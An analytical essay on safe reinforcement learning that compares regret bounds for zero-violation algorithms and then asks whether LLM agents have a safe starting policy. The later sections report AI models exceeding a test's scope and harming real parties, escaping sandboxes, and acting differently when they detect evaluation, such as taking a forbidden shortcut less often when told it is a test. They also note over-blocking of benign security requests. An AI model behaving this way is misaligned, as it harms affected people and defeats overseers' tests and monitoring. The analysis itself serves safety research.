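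If no such reason exists, the operator has to run something else, and none of these algorithms includes a second starting policy. Doing nothing is an option for a parked car, but it can black out a power grid. The operator of a system like the grid would need a reserve policy before learning begins, with evidence for its safety that doesn't come from the log or simulator used to judge the first policy. Otherwise the mistake that made the first policy look safe could also make an unsafe reserve look safe.

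## What a very small margin costs

A starting policy can be safe, and its claimed cost exactly right, and still leave the learner very little to work with. Suppose the policy costs 1.9 per episode and the operator knows this for certain (though confirming such a small slack by running the policy can take tens of thousands of episodes). The margin is then d = 0.1. Under the mixing rule of S-OPS, a candidate with a pessimistic cost of w = 10 runs with probability

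d / (w − b) = 0.1 / 8.1 = 1/81,

compared with one episode in nine when b = 1. The worst-case expected cost is 2 either way, so the smaller margin makes nothing more dangerous. The learner just waits nine times as long for each look at an unfamiliar policy.

The handicap shrinks slowly as the learner's estimates improve. When w has fallen to 3, the candidate runs in one episode out of 11, whereas with b = 1 it would run in half of them. A candidate runs in half the episodes once its pessimistic cost exceeds the threshold by no more than the margin. With d = 0.1, the learner has to bring w down to 2.1 to reach that point.

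### How regret grows as the margin shrinks

Let T be the number of episodes (K in earlier formulas). Most regret bounds for zero-violation algorithms contain the term √T/d. The √T comes from the error in estimated costs, which is roughly 1/√n after n observations and adds up to about 2√T over T episodes. The 1/d comes from the safety constraint. If a candidate's pessimistic cost exceeds the threshold by e, the mixing rule requires an average of e/d episodes of the starting policy for every episode of the candidate, and the learner gives up reward in each of those starting-policy episodes. An excess of 1 requires one such episode when d = 1 and ten when d = 0.1.

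The same factor appears in algorithms that choose their blends by optimisation. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, study repeated choices among a fixed list of options, with costs and rewards between 0 and 1 and one option known to be safe. Let β be the error radius around each average. The best safe policy costs at most τ, but its pessimistic cost can be as high as τ + 2β, so the learner may follow it only with probability

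d / (d + 2β)

and must otherwise take the safe option. For β = 0.05, that probability is a half if d = 0.1 and one in 11 if d = 0.01. Such a diluted policy earns little, and a learner that judged it by its earnings might never look into it. The algorithm, OPB, therefore adds (1 + 2/d)β to every average reward, which is just enough to make the blend look at least as good as the best policy really is. The bonus is 21 times the error radius for d = 0.1 and 201 times for d = 0.01. Mediocre options get the bonus too, so the learner takes longer to give up on them.

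OptPess-LP, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, has a similar bonus. In the two-state, two-action problem from the first section, it multiplies the error range by 861 when d = 1 and by 8,421 when d = 0.1.

OptPess-LP also has a 1/d² term in its regret bound, because it runs only the starting policy until the allowance for uncertainty is at most half the margin. If the margin is a tenth as large, the estimates must be ten times as precise, which takes a hundred times as many episodes. In the two-state problem, the wait grows from 4.6 million episodes to about 460 million.

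*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces DOPE+, a refinement of DOPE that shortens this phase. DOPE assumes that a wrong prediction at any step could change the total cost by the full H. DOPE+ makes a smaller allowance for error, because the random variation over a whole episode is much smaller than H such errors would suggest. Its initial phase lasts on the order of H³S²A/d² episodes, a tenth of DOPE's when H = 10. In the two-state problem, that is 8,000 episodes when d = 1, but still 800,000 when d = 0.1.

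S-OPS has no such phase and tries candidates from the first episode. Stradi and colleagues still proved only a bound of √T/d² for margins below 1, because their analysis allowed for the possibility that candidates might run at the lowest possible rate throughout. Zuo and Stradi lowered the bound to √T/d without changing the algorithm, by accounting for the fact that the rate rises as w falls.

Zuo and Stradi recommend dividing costs by episode length to compare these results. In the running example, a margin of 0.1 then becomes d = 0.01. If the safest policy in the environment has a cost of 1, the Slater margin of 1 becomes ρ = 0.1. The table shows how the bounds depend on T and d, leaving out constants, logarithms and problem size.

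| Algorithm | Regret bound | For T = 1,000,000 and d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| OPB | √T/d | 100,000 |
| OptPess-LP | √T/d + 1/d² | 110,000 |
| DOPE+ | √T/d + 1/d² | 110,000 |
| S-OPS, original proof | √T/d² | 10,000,000 |
| S-OPS, newer proof | √T/d | 100,000 |

These figures show how sensitive each bound is to the margin, not how much a learner would actually lose. With the factors for H, S and A put back, the DOPE+ bound for a million episodes of the two-state problem is about 2.5 million when the margin is 1 per episode and 170 million when it is 0.1. No learner could lose more than 10 million in that time, so the bound at the smaller margin doesn't limit the loss any further.

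### When the starting policy already earns a lot

A small margin forces the learner to spend many episodes on its starting policy, which matters less if that policy is good. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, make this precise for single decisions. If the safe option has a reward of r₀ and the largest conceivable reward is 1, their bound grows with

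(1 − r₀) / (τ − c₀),

the safe option's shortfall in reward divided by its margin. They have in mind options such as a company's current strategy, which is safe and performs reasonably well.

Suppose the same ratio applied to the running example, where the largest conceivable reward is 10. An incumbent with a reward of 4 and a cost of 1 has a ratio of 6/1 = 6. A parked car, with no reward and no cost, has a ratio of 10/2 = 5, so it would be a slightly better starting policy. If the incumbent had a cost of 1.9, its ratio would be 60, and it would need a reward of 9.5 to match the parked car's ratio.

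This may explain why Bura and colleagues found somewhat lower regret with less cautious starting policies. They computed each one as the best policy under a stricter limit, so the less cautious ones probably earned more reward.

### How MA-OPS finds a policy with more slack

All the bounds in the table depend on the margin of the supplied policy. Other policies in the same environment may have a much larger margin. Zuo and Stradi's MA-OPS algorithm searches for one of these without breaking the limit, then uses it as the new starting policy. They describe it as the first algorithm that can do this safely.

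The search begins with a candidate that chooses actions uniformly at random, mixed with the starting policy in the usual way. After each run of the candidate, the learner updates its estimates and goes through four steps.

1. It considers every policy, and every environment that the data allow, and works out the largest slack that any policy could have if all costs were at the lower ends of their ranges. This optimistic estimate, written ρ̄, is at least as large as the true Slater margin ρ while the error ranges hold. The policy that attains it becomes the next candidate. If ρ̄ is at most 2d, the search ends and the learner keeps its old starting policy, which must already have at least half of the largest possible slack.
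2. It works out the candidate's pessimistic cost w, using the upper ends of the cost ranges and the least favourable transition probabilities. The candidate's slack is then at least τ − w.
3. If τ − w is at least ρ̄/2, the search ends. The candidate becomes the new starting policy, with w as its claimed cost.
4. Otherwise, the learner mixes the candidate with the old starting policy by the same rule as S-OPS, so that the expected cost stays within τ, and waits until the candidate has run once more.

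Take b = 1.9 and a safest policy that costs 1, so that d = 0.1 and ρ = 1. The random candidate has w = 10 and runs in one episode out of 81. Later, ρ̄ might be 1.8 and the current candidate's w might be 5. This candidate has no proven slack yet and runs in one episode out of 31. When ρ̄ is 1.3 and w is 1.7, the candidate is provably safe and runs in every episode, but its proven slack of 0.3 is less than half of ρ̄, so the search continues. It ends when, say, ρ̄ is 1.1 and w is 1.4, because the proven slack of 0.6 exceeds half of ρ̄, which is 0.55.

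S-OPS then takes over for the remaining episodes with b = 1.4. An unknown policy with a pessimistic cost of 10 now runs in about one in 14 episodes instead of one in 81. S-OPS starts its counts from zero, so it doesn't reuse the data from the search.

The learner aims for half of ρ because it never knows ρ exactly. Proving that a policy has the largest possible slack would require extremely precise estimates, and the learner would gain at most a factor of two.

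### How long the search takes

The search has to narrow the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates of slack to about ρ/2. Since errors shrink as 1/√n, this takes about 1/ρ² runs of the candidates. Before each run, the learner waits for an average of (w − τ)/d episodes if w exceeds τ. The excesses w − τ add up to about √n over n runs, which is 1/ρ for n = 1/ρ². The total wait is therefore about

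1/ρ × 1/d = 1/(dρ).

The waits get shorter as the candidates' pessimistic costs fall. Accounting for this removes a factor of 1/ρ from the cruder estimate of 1/(dρ²), which assumes that every run has the longest possible wait, about 1/d.

After the search, the new starting policy has a margin of at least ρ/2, so the regret from S-OPS is about √T/ρ. The complete bound is

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ).

For T = 1,000,000, d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the bound for MA-OPS is 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000, compared with 100,000 for S-OPS alone. If d were 0.001, the bound for S-OPS would rise to a million, or one unit of reward per episode, while the bound for MA-OPS would rise only to 20,000. The supplied margin now affects a term that stays the same however long the learner runs.

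This also means that overstating the claimed cost as a precaution does less harm with MA-OPS than with S-OPS. It increases the whole S-OPS bound, but with MA-OPS it only lengthens the search and does not change the √T/ρ term.

With 10 states, 5 actions, ten-step episodes and ρ = 1, the search still takes on the order of five million candidate runs, ignoring constants and logarithms. CSTRL-US, which breaks the limit while searching for a safe policy, takes the same number. But with d = 0.1, MA-OPS needs about 50 million episodes in all, because it spends most of them on the old starting policy. Staying safe makes the search roughly ρ/d times as long. A fleet of a thousand cars, each running one episode a minute, would finish the unsafe search in three and a half days and the safe one in five weeks.

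### Why a better algorithm would not help much

Zuo and Stradi also prove that every algorithm with the zero-violation guarantee has regret of at least √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), up to a constant factor, in some environment. Their proof uses two pairs of environments that a learner can hardly tell apart.

For the 1/(dρ) term, let the threshold be 0.5 and each episode consist of one choice among three options. The starting option costs 0.49 and earns nothing. Two new options both earn the full reward. One of them costs 0.4 on average and the other 0.7, but the learner doesn't know which is which. Here d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1. A choice that is safe whichever way round the costs are can give the new options a total probability of at most

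2d / (ρ + 2d) = 0.02 / 0.12 = 1/6.

If each trial has a cost of either 0 or 1, the learner needs about 30 trials to tell an average cost of 0.4 from 0.7 with 95 per cent confidence. At one trial every six episodes, that takes about 180 episodes. With d = 0.001, the learner tries the new options in only one episode in 51, so 30 trials take about 1,500 episodes.

In general, the safe share of trials is about d/ρ. The evidence from a single trial is proportional to the square of the difference in cost, and so to ρ². The average safe episode therefore provides information proportional to the product of the two, dρ. A learner needs a fixed amount of information to decide which option is safe, so it needs about 1/(dρ) episodes. A better algorithm can't avoid this, because the limit is the amount of information in the data.

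The √T/ρ term comes from a case where an attractive option either exactly meets the limit or exceeds it by a tiny amount. For a million episodes, Zuo and Stradi set that amount to 1/8,000, which is too small to detect in that many episodes. The learner therefore has to guard against the excess by taking other options in about 0.12 per cent of episodes when ρ = 0.1, or 1,250 episodes altogether. With a smaller ρ, even the safest option offsets less of the excess, so the learner has to use it more often. Stradi and colleagues had already shown that the term also applies to learners that may break the limit, as long as their total violation grows more slowly than √T.

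An earlier lower bound by Pacchiano and colleagues contains 1/d² instead of 1/(dρ). The two expressions are equal when the starting policy already has the largest possible slack, since then d = ρ.

The upper and lower bounds depend on T, d and ρ in the same way, but their constants differ. The lower bound's constant is so small that, for d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the search term guarantees a loss of less than one unit of reward. A better algorithm could therefore still be much faster in practice, although it couldn't change how the loss depends on T, d and ρ.

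### Margins that no search can improve

If ρ is small, MA-OPS has no policy with a large margin to find. With ρ = 0.001 and a million episodes, √T/ρ is already a million. ρ is small when every available policy runs close to the limit, for example on a power grid that is overloaded whatever the controller does. The operator then has to change the system, perhaps by adding a line or giving the controller a new action, so that some policy has more slack.

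At d = 0 the method cannot start, because the mixing rule gives every candidate that might break the limit a probability of zero. A clone of an expert who uses the whole allowance would have d = 0. A margin just above zero lets the method start but makes the search very long. With d = 0.000001 and ρ = 0.1, the search takes about ten million episodes, ignoring constant factors, so an operator who planned for a million would complete only a small part of it.

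The result also covers only problems small enough for the learner to count its visits to every state. Bura and colleagues name the same limitation for DOPE. A car's cameras almost never record the same image twice, so a learner that treated each image as a state would visit almost every state only once and have no useful estimates. Zuo and Stradi report no experiments, and nobody has yet shown how MA-OPS performs even on a simulated car. Their theorem is strong evidence that a small initial margin need not slow learning forever, but only in environments with few states, fixed cost distributions and many episodes.

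### Raising the threshold

An operator can quickly get a larger margin by raising τ. With b = 1.9, raising τ from 2 to 3 increases the margin from 0.1 to 1.1, and an unknown candidate runs in about one episode in seven instead of one in 81. The starting policy behaves exactly as before, and only the amount of harm the learner may do has changed. At τ = 2, the learner's policies can do at most 0.1 more harm per episode than the present system, or 100,000 more over a million episodes. At τ = 3, they can do up to 1.1 million more over the same number of episodes, and the zero-violation guarantee still holds.

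The experiments by Pacchiano and colleagues isolate the benefit of a high threshold. Their learner chose among four options, starting from one with no cost and a reward of 0.1. The best option had a reward of 0.7 and a cost of 0.2. Regret grew as the researchers lowered the threshold in stages to 0.2. Only the margin differed between stages, because the starting policy was the same and the best option stayed within the limit throughout. In a case like this, a higher threshold speeds up learning without changing the final policy. But an operator can't know beforehand that the best policy will leave the extra allowance unused. More often, one would expect a learner that maximises reward to use it.

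A higher threshold can also stop MA-OPS from finding a better policy. At τ = 3, the safest policy in the example has a slack of 2, and the old starting policy has a slack of 1.1. Because 1.1 is more than half of 2, the search can end without replacing the old policy. If the operator later returned to τ = 2, that policy's margin would be 0.1 again.

Good reasons to raise a threshold concern the harm, not how fast the learner improves. For example, an engineer may have set it at half the harm that people would accept. The cleanest procedure is to set τ before anyone measures the starting policy. Otherwise, an operator who measures a cost of 2.3 can set τ to 3 and report a strictly safe starting policy with a margin of 0.7.

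## Whether open-ended agents have a safe starting policy

A car, a drone or a power grid does one kind of job, and its engineers can list most of what may go wrong. An open-ended agent takes on whatever task a user describes. Companies usually build such agents around a large language model, a program that learns to predict text, and let it browse the web, run code and send messages. To keep learning while it works and never break a safety limit, such an agent needs a safe starting policy as much as a car does.

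### What the theory takes for granted

The expected cost C(π) is an average over episodes, so it has a definite value only if the same action in the same state always has the same expected cost, every episode starts afresh, and the mix of tasks stays the same.

An agent can delete a spare copy of a file without doing harm, but deleting the only backup may ruin a company. An engineer could describe the state in enough detail to tell these cases apart, but then the same state would hardly ever recur, as with images from a car's cameras. People also disagree about what counts as harm. For example, an agent that haggles hard saves its user money at somebody else's expense.

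An open-ended agent's episodes don't start afresh, since a message it sent yesterday is still in the recipient's inbox today. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful, and that trial and error works only if irreparable harm is impossible.

The mix of tasks changes partly because agents improve. As users come to trust an agent, they give it more delicate tasks, such as moving money, and its average cost rises, as the driving controller's did in the wetter city. If routine tasks cost 0.5 each and delicate ones cost 10, the same policy exceeds the limit once a sixth of the tasks are delicate.

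### Refusal as the null action

For a language model, doing nothing means refusing every request. Suppose one request in 20 is urgent, such as a question about a child who has swallowed tablets, and refusing an urgent request has a cost of 10. Refusing everything then has an expected cost of 0.5, which is 1.5 below the limit. So an open-ended agent may well have a strictly safe starting policy under the formal definition.

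A learner can do little when its safe starting policy is to refuse. If an untested candidate policy could cost up to 10 in an episode, the mixing rule of S-OPS runs it in about one episode out of six, and the agent refuses in the others. The maximum is 10 only because the theory caps the cost of each step at 1, and no such cap applies to an agent with access to a company's accounts. If the worst episode could cost a million, the candidate would run in one episode out of 667,000.

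Developers therefore block only some requests. Anthropic sells one model in two forms: Claude Fable, which is open to everyone, and Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is for vetted organisations. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, explains that classifiers in Fable block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. An older Claude model answers instead, so the fallback is closer to an incumbent policy than to giving no answer. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than the previous version. If the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, as Anthropic says, more than half of the earlier blocks added nothing to safety.

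Those blocks did have a drawback, because a hospital security team that cannot get help testing its own network may leave a hole open for an attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 acknowledges that the classifiers will continue to block some benign uses out of caution. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the opposite problem. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards, it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often.

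Refusal is harder to define once a task is under way. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database. It has deleted half of them from the old one, and the copies are in a temporary store that empties itself at midnight. If the agent stops now, those records will be lost. It could also finish the job, restore the old database or call somebody, and an engineer would have to decide in advance which of these counts as refusal. An engineer can calculate what happens to a car in a bend if nobody steers, but what happens when this agent stops depends on software that the engineer may never have seen.

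### Deployed models as incumbents

The obvious choice of starting policy is a model that the public already uses, because its developers have tested it and it has a record in real conditions. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended.

One of AISI's own tests shows why. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. If each of those runs had a cost of 10 and the others had a cost of 0, the average would be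 2.1, just above the threshold in the running example. With so few runs, the true average could be as high as 3.4. Ordinary users do not get the model in this form, so the figure does not describe normal use. But in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the incident on motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, as well as on the test conditions.

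Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, was less likely than earlier models to escape from sandboxes (isolated test environments) in controlled tests. The escape rate was still above zero, but a starting policy needs only a reliable upper bound on its cost.

Detected misconduct gives a lower bound on how much misconduct occurs, but showing that a starting policy is safe requires an upper bound. When AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests, it treated the results as lower bounds because the monitor might miss some cases. To get an upper bound, an operator would need to know how much the monitor misses, including kinds of misconduct that nobody has thought to look for.

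### When a model can tell that it is being tested

The methods for measuring slack also assume that a policy acts the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. In 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

Suppose 1,000 test runs contain no harm, and harm is scored as 10. The rule of three from the section on measuring slack then gives b = 30/1,000 = 0.03. If only the 4 per cent of runs without such reasoning are informative about real use, b rises to 30/40 = 0.75. Even those 40 runs may be unreliable, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

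A model can consider that it may be being tested without changing what it does, but there is some evidence that Mythos 5.2 does change its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audit of the model, in which an investigator with access to the model's internal workings reviewed each transcript. Awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates the size or direction of the effect.

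In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57 against 53 per cent). If a shortcut costs 10, an operator who had only the labelled runs would estimate an average cost of 0.7 per run and a slack of 1.3, while the unlabelled runs cost 3.4 on average. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the unlabelled runs were also tests.

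Hsu and Arnesen (2026), of OpenAI, found the reverse in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test measured improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed a test's purpose wrongly.

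So a slack measured in tests can be too large or too small, and more runs do not help, because they narrow the error radius around the average but leave a bias of unknown size and direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that test awareness may be more common than the company thinks. According to Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, OpenAI has acknowledged that this awareness grows with each generation of models and makes it harder to measure how often they break rules outside the laboratory. Hsu and Arnesen propose continually comparing tests with real use. This seems right, but records of real use exist only after people have been exposed to the policy.

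### Quantilizers

Before any further training, a pretrained model mostly imitates the people who wrote its training text. Few people wipe a company's servers, so a policy that stays close to ordinary human conduct might be a reasonable starting point. But the text also includes the work of fraudsters, and the model imitates imperfectly, as any cloned policy does. Even if engineers had a distribution of human-like plans that they trusted, a learner would have to depart from it to do better than people do.

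In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor proposed a cautious way to depart from a trusted distribution of plans. *New paper* (2015), the announcement from her employer, the research institute MIRI, gives the example of a program that must make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's quantilizer ranks the plans in the trusted distribution by estimated reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. A simple approximation with q = 0.05 draws 20 plans from the distribution and carries out the one with the highest estimated reward.

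Let γ(a) be the probability of plan a in the trusted distribution. Since the quantilizer draws only from a fraction q of that distribution, it picks a with probability at most γ(a)/q. Adding up over all plans gives

C(quantilizer) ≤ C(trusted) / q,

whatever the cost function is. For open-ended agents this is a considerable attraction, because nobody has to write down the cost of each action. The operator needs only one number, the average cost of the trusted distribution. If that is 0.1, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 costs at most 2.

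Any error in the claimed cost is also divided by q, so an error of ε becomes ε/q, or 20ε here, whereas under S-OPS it adds at most ε. If the trusted distribution really costs 0.15, the bound is 3. The operator needs q to be at least b/τ, so a starting policy with b = 1 allows a choice only from the better half of the plans, which is hardly any optimisation. With τ = 0.001 for irreversible harm and q = 0.01, b must be at most 0.00001, and establishing a b that low requires three million episodes without harm.

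The formula holds only under two further conditions. First, the quantilizer has to choose among plans for the whole episode. If it chooses separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.5, the factor is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 instead of 2. Second, costs can't be negative. If half of the trusted plans do harm of 3 and the other half prevent harm of 3, the average is 0 and the formula gives a maximum expected cost of 0 for any q. But a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might pick only from the harmful half, for a cost of 3. This is a serious gap for tasks with wide effects on the world, where much good and much harm may cancel out in the human average.

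### How much a KL penalty permits

Developers of language models more often use a softer restraint. They train the model to earn reward and subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the pretrained one. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where π₀(y) is the reference model's probability of behaviour y and π(y) is the trained model's. Natural logarithms give the result in units called nats.

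If π₀ gives some behaviour a probability of one in a million and π does it every time, the divergence is ln(10⁶), or about 13.8 nats. This is small for such a drastic change because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 has a divergence of at most ln 20, or about 3 nats, and can raise a one-in-a-million risk only to one in 50,000. A policy constrained only to stay within 3 nats of π₀ can raise the same risk to about one in four.

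A penalty has a further peculiarity. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the divergence:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( R(y) / β ).

With β = 0.1, a behaviour that starts with a one-in-a-million probability rises to about 2 per cent if it earns 1 more unit of reward than everything else the model might do. The probability is 77 per cent if the advantage is 1.5, and 99.8 per cent if it is 2. A modest error in the reward function can therefore make a very rare behaviour the usual one.

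The formula also offers some reassurance, because any behaviour with a probability of exactly zero under π₀ stays at zero whatever the reward. If the reference model were a careful person, this would rule out many behaviours.

### Why an imitator is a weak anchor

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this protection largely disappears when the reference model only imitates the person. Suppose the staff of a company never delete the customer database, but an imitator trained on their work gives deletion a probability of 0.0001. Training corrects this error only weakly, because it adds almost nothing to the imitator's training loss. A learner can then make deletion certain with a divergence from the imitator of ln(10,000) ≈ 9.2 nats, although its divergence from the staff themselves would be infinite.

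There is reason to expect such errors in new situations even from a good imitator. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might describe the demonstrators and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. For any program that fits the data so far, a second program acts identically until some event that has never happened, and then does whatever earns the most reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the first one's weight, and a learner that waits for the event can adopt its behaviour with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats.

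More demonstrations help very little. They only remove the simplest events from the set of unprecedented ones, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event left in that set grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with the road conditions that keep surprising the developers of self-driving cars despite enormous datasets.

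How much this matters depends on program lengths that nobody knows. The extra program has to describe the event, the reward and a way to search for good plans. If that takes 1,000 bits, the learner needs up to 693 nats of divergence. An agent allowed to diverge by 0.001 nats per token (a word or piece of a word) can accumulate that much in fewer than 700,000 tokens, so the limit should apply to the total over the agent's lifetime.

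The paper's experiment used Mixtral, an openly available language model, as the imitator. An agent played a teacher in a 256-token conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. It could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats in total. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward each time. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty exchanges into the conversation. With 10 nats, it shifted toward silence too, but could not maintain it as reliably.

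GPT-3.5, another language model, compared the transcripts and preferred untrained Mixtral to the 20-nat agent in 89 per cent of pairs and to the 10-nat agent in 85 per cent. A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the imitator does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent like this in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." The imitator evidently assigned too high a probability to this silence. When the researchers lengthened the conversation without raising the budget, silence was at least as frequent as before.

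This is good evidence that a learner can push an imitator into a simple, inhuman pattern while incurring only a small penalty, but it is weak evidence of danger. The silence was harmless, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not confirm the theory's claim that reward-maximising plans are simple. Their ideal imitator would also need unlimited computation. Still, the argument gets stronger as models improve, because a better planner finds more of the behaviours that the imitator failed to rule out.

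### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues suggest a different anchor. Their pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of a person assigns to it, instead of averaging over the models. Suppose one model assigns probability 0.7 to the person sending a report and 0.3 to waiting. Another assigns 0.5 to sending, 0.3 to waiting and 0.2 to deleting the report. The lowest values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.8. With the remaining probability of 0.2, the imitator asks a human what to do.

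If the true description of the person is among the plausible models, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the person would. Any limit on divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. Requests for help also become rare. The sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite however long the agent runs, so the probability cannot stay above 1 per cent forever. But no known method computes this imitator at a realistic scale. Training several ordinary models and taking the lowest probability any of them gives each action is an approximation, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models may leave out the same thing.

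The idea of a mentor goes back to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which describes an agent that plans for the worst of the environments it considers plausible and may hand any decision to a mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never causes an event that has not happened before. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. The proof assumes that the true environment is among those the agent considers. The guarantee also doesn't cover events that have happened before, so if the mentor once deleted a backup by mistake, the agent may do so too.

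*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* examines how many questions an agent must ask its mentor. The agent tries to maximise its chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe. This is demanding, because a risk of one in a thousand per decision leaves only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 decisions. In general, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a constant rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, much as in the example of the two corridors. The agent can ask less and less often only if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn and similar situations call for similar decisions. Both conditions are plausible for a machine with a few controls, but they are much less clearly met for an agent that drafts contracts one day and configures servers the next.

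In all these results, the safety of the first episodes depends on the mentor, so the mentor is in effect the starting policy, and somebody has to know its cost. Real supervisors get tired, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved about 93 per cent of its permission requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. Most requests were presumably harmless, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness. But suppose an agent makes ten requests per episode, one request in 100 would do harm of 10, and the user approves 93 per cent of them without reading. The expected cost is then 10 × 0.01 × 0.93 × 10 = 0.93, while an attentive user who understood every request would keep it at 0. The agent also has to wait for an answer, and waiting is a null action with its own risks, as when Waymo's cars held up the drivers behind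 them during the San Francisco power cut.

### The case that a baseline can be built

An agent with a limited job may still have a safe starting policy. One example is an agent that repairs software in an isolated copy of a company's code, without internet access. After each task, the operator restores the copy from a snapshot, so each episode starts afresh. A programmer reviews the result before anyone uses it. The remaining harms, such as a flaw the reviewer misses, are few enough to list, and the isolation limits the damage from the worst episode. Anthropic similarly argues that capable agents become deployable when control over their environment limits the damage they can do. The software agent can also complete the 14,000 episodes in the earlier estimation example far faster than a car can.

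For wider tasks, the most ambitious proposal is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain and predict the world but have no goals of its own and take no actions. They suggest using it, among other things, as a guardrail on agents. Before an agent acts, it would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate was too high.

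A guardrail of this kind could in principle produce both a starting policy and its claimed cost. Suppose it blocks every action with a probability of harm above 0.01, and a harm costs at most 10. Over ten steps, the permitted actions have an expected cost of at most 10 × 0.01 × 10 = 1, so b = 1, provided that blocking an action does no harm itself. Nobody has to foresee the tasks, because the system judges each action as it comes. If the system really has no goals, it also has no reason to behave better in tests, so its accuracy in tests would be a fairer guide to its accuracy in use. Engineers need only an upper bound on the harm, which they could get by making the estimates pessimistic.

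### The case that none exists outside narrow domains

The sum above depends on the estimates being right for the actions that the agent proposes. A capable agent searches for actions that earn a high reward and pass the test, so it will favour any harmful action that the guardrail wrongly passes. Cohen and colleagues' objection to imitators applies here with little change. If the true probability of harm for the selected actions is three times the estimate, the policy's cost can reach 3 instead of 1. Checks on typical actions would not reveal this error, because it occurs in atypical ones. The proposal also needs a definition of harm that covers every task, which is the cost function that open-ended agents lack.

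A long record does not establish that the starting policy is safe either, because the agent and its work keep changing. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version ten weeks later. As with Waymo's software, each version has its own true cost. The agents' access also changes, so an older record may understate the harm they can do. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude routinely had enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access the company would have rejected outright a year earlier.

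The two cases differ mainly over whether anyone can limit the harm of an action without understanding the task it belongs to. For the software agent, the isolated copy limits the harm, whatever the agent writes. An agent that negotiates, gives medical advice or publishes articles acts through other people, and restoring a snapshot can't undo what those people have already read and acted on. For these agents, the sceptical case seems stronger at present. Refusing at the first step is the only starting policy whose consequences an operator can estimate with much confidence, but it permits so little exploration that the agent would hardly learn anything.
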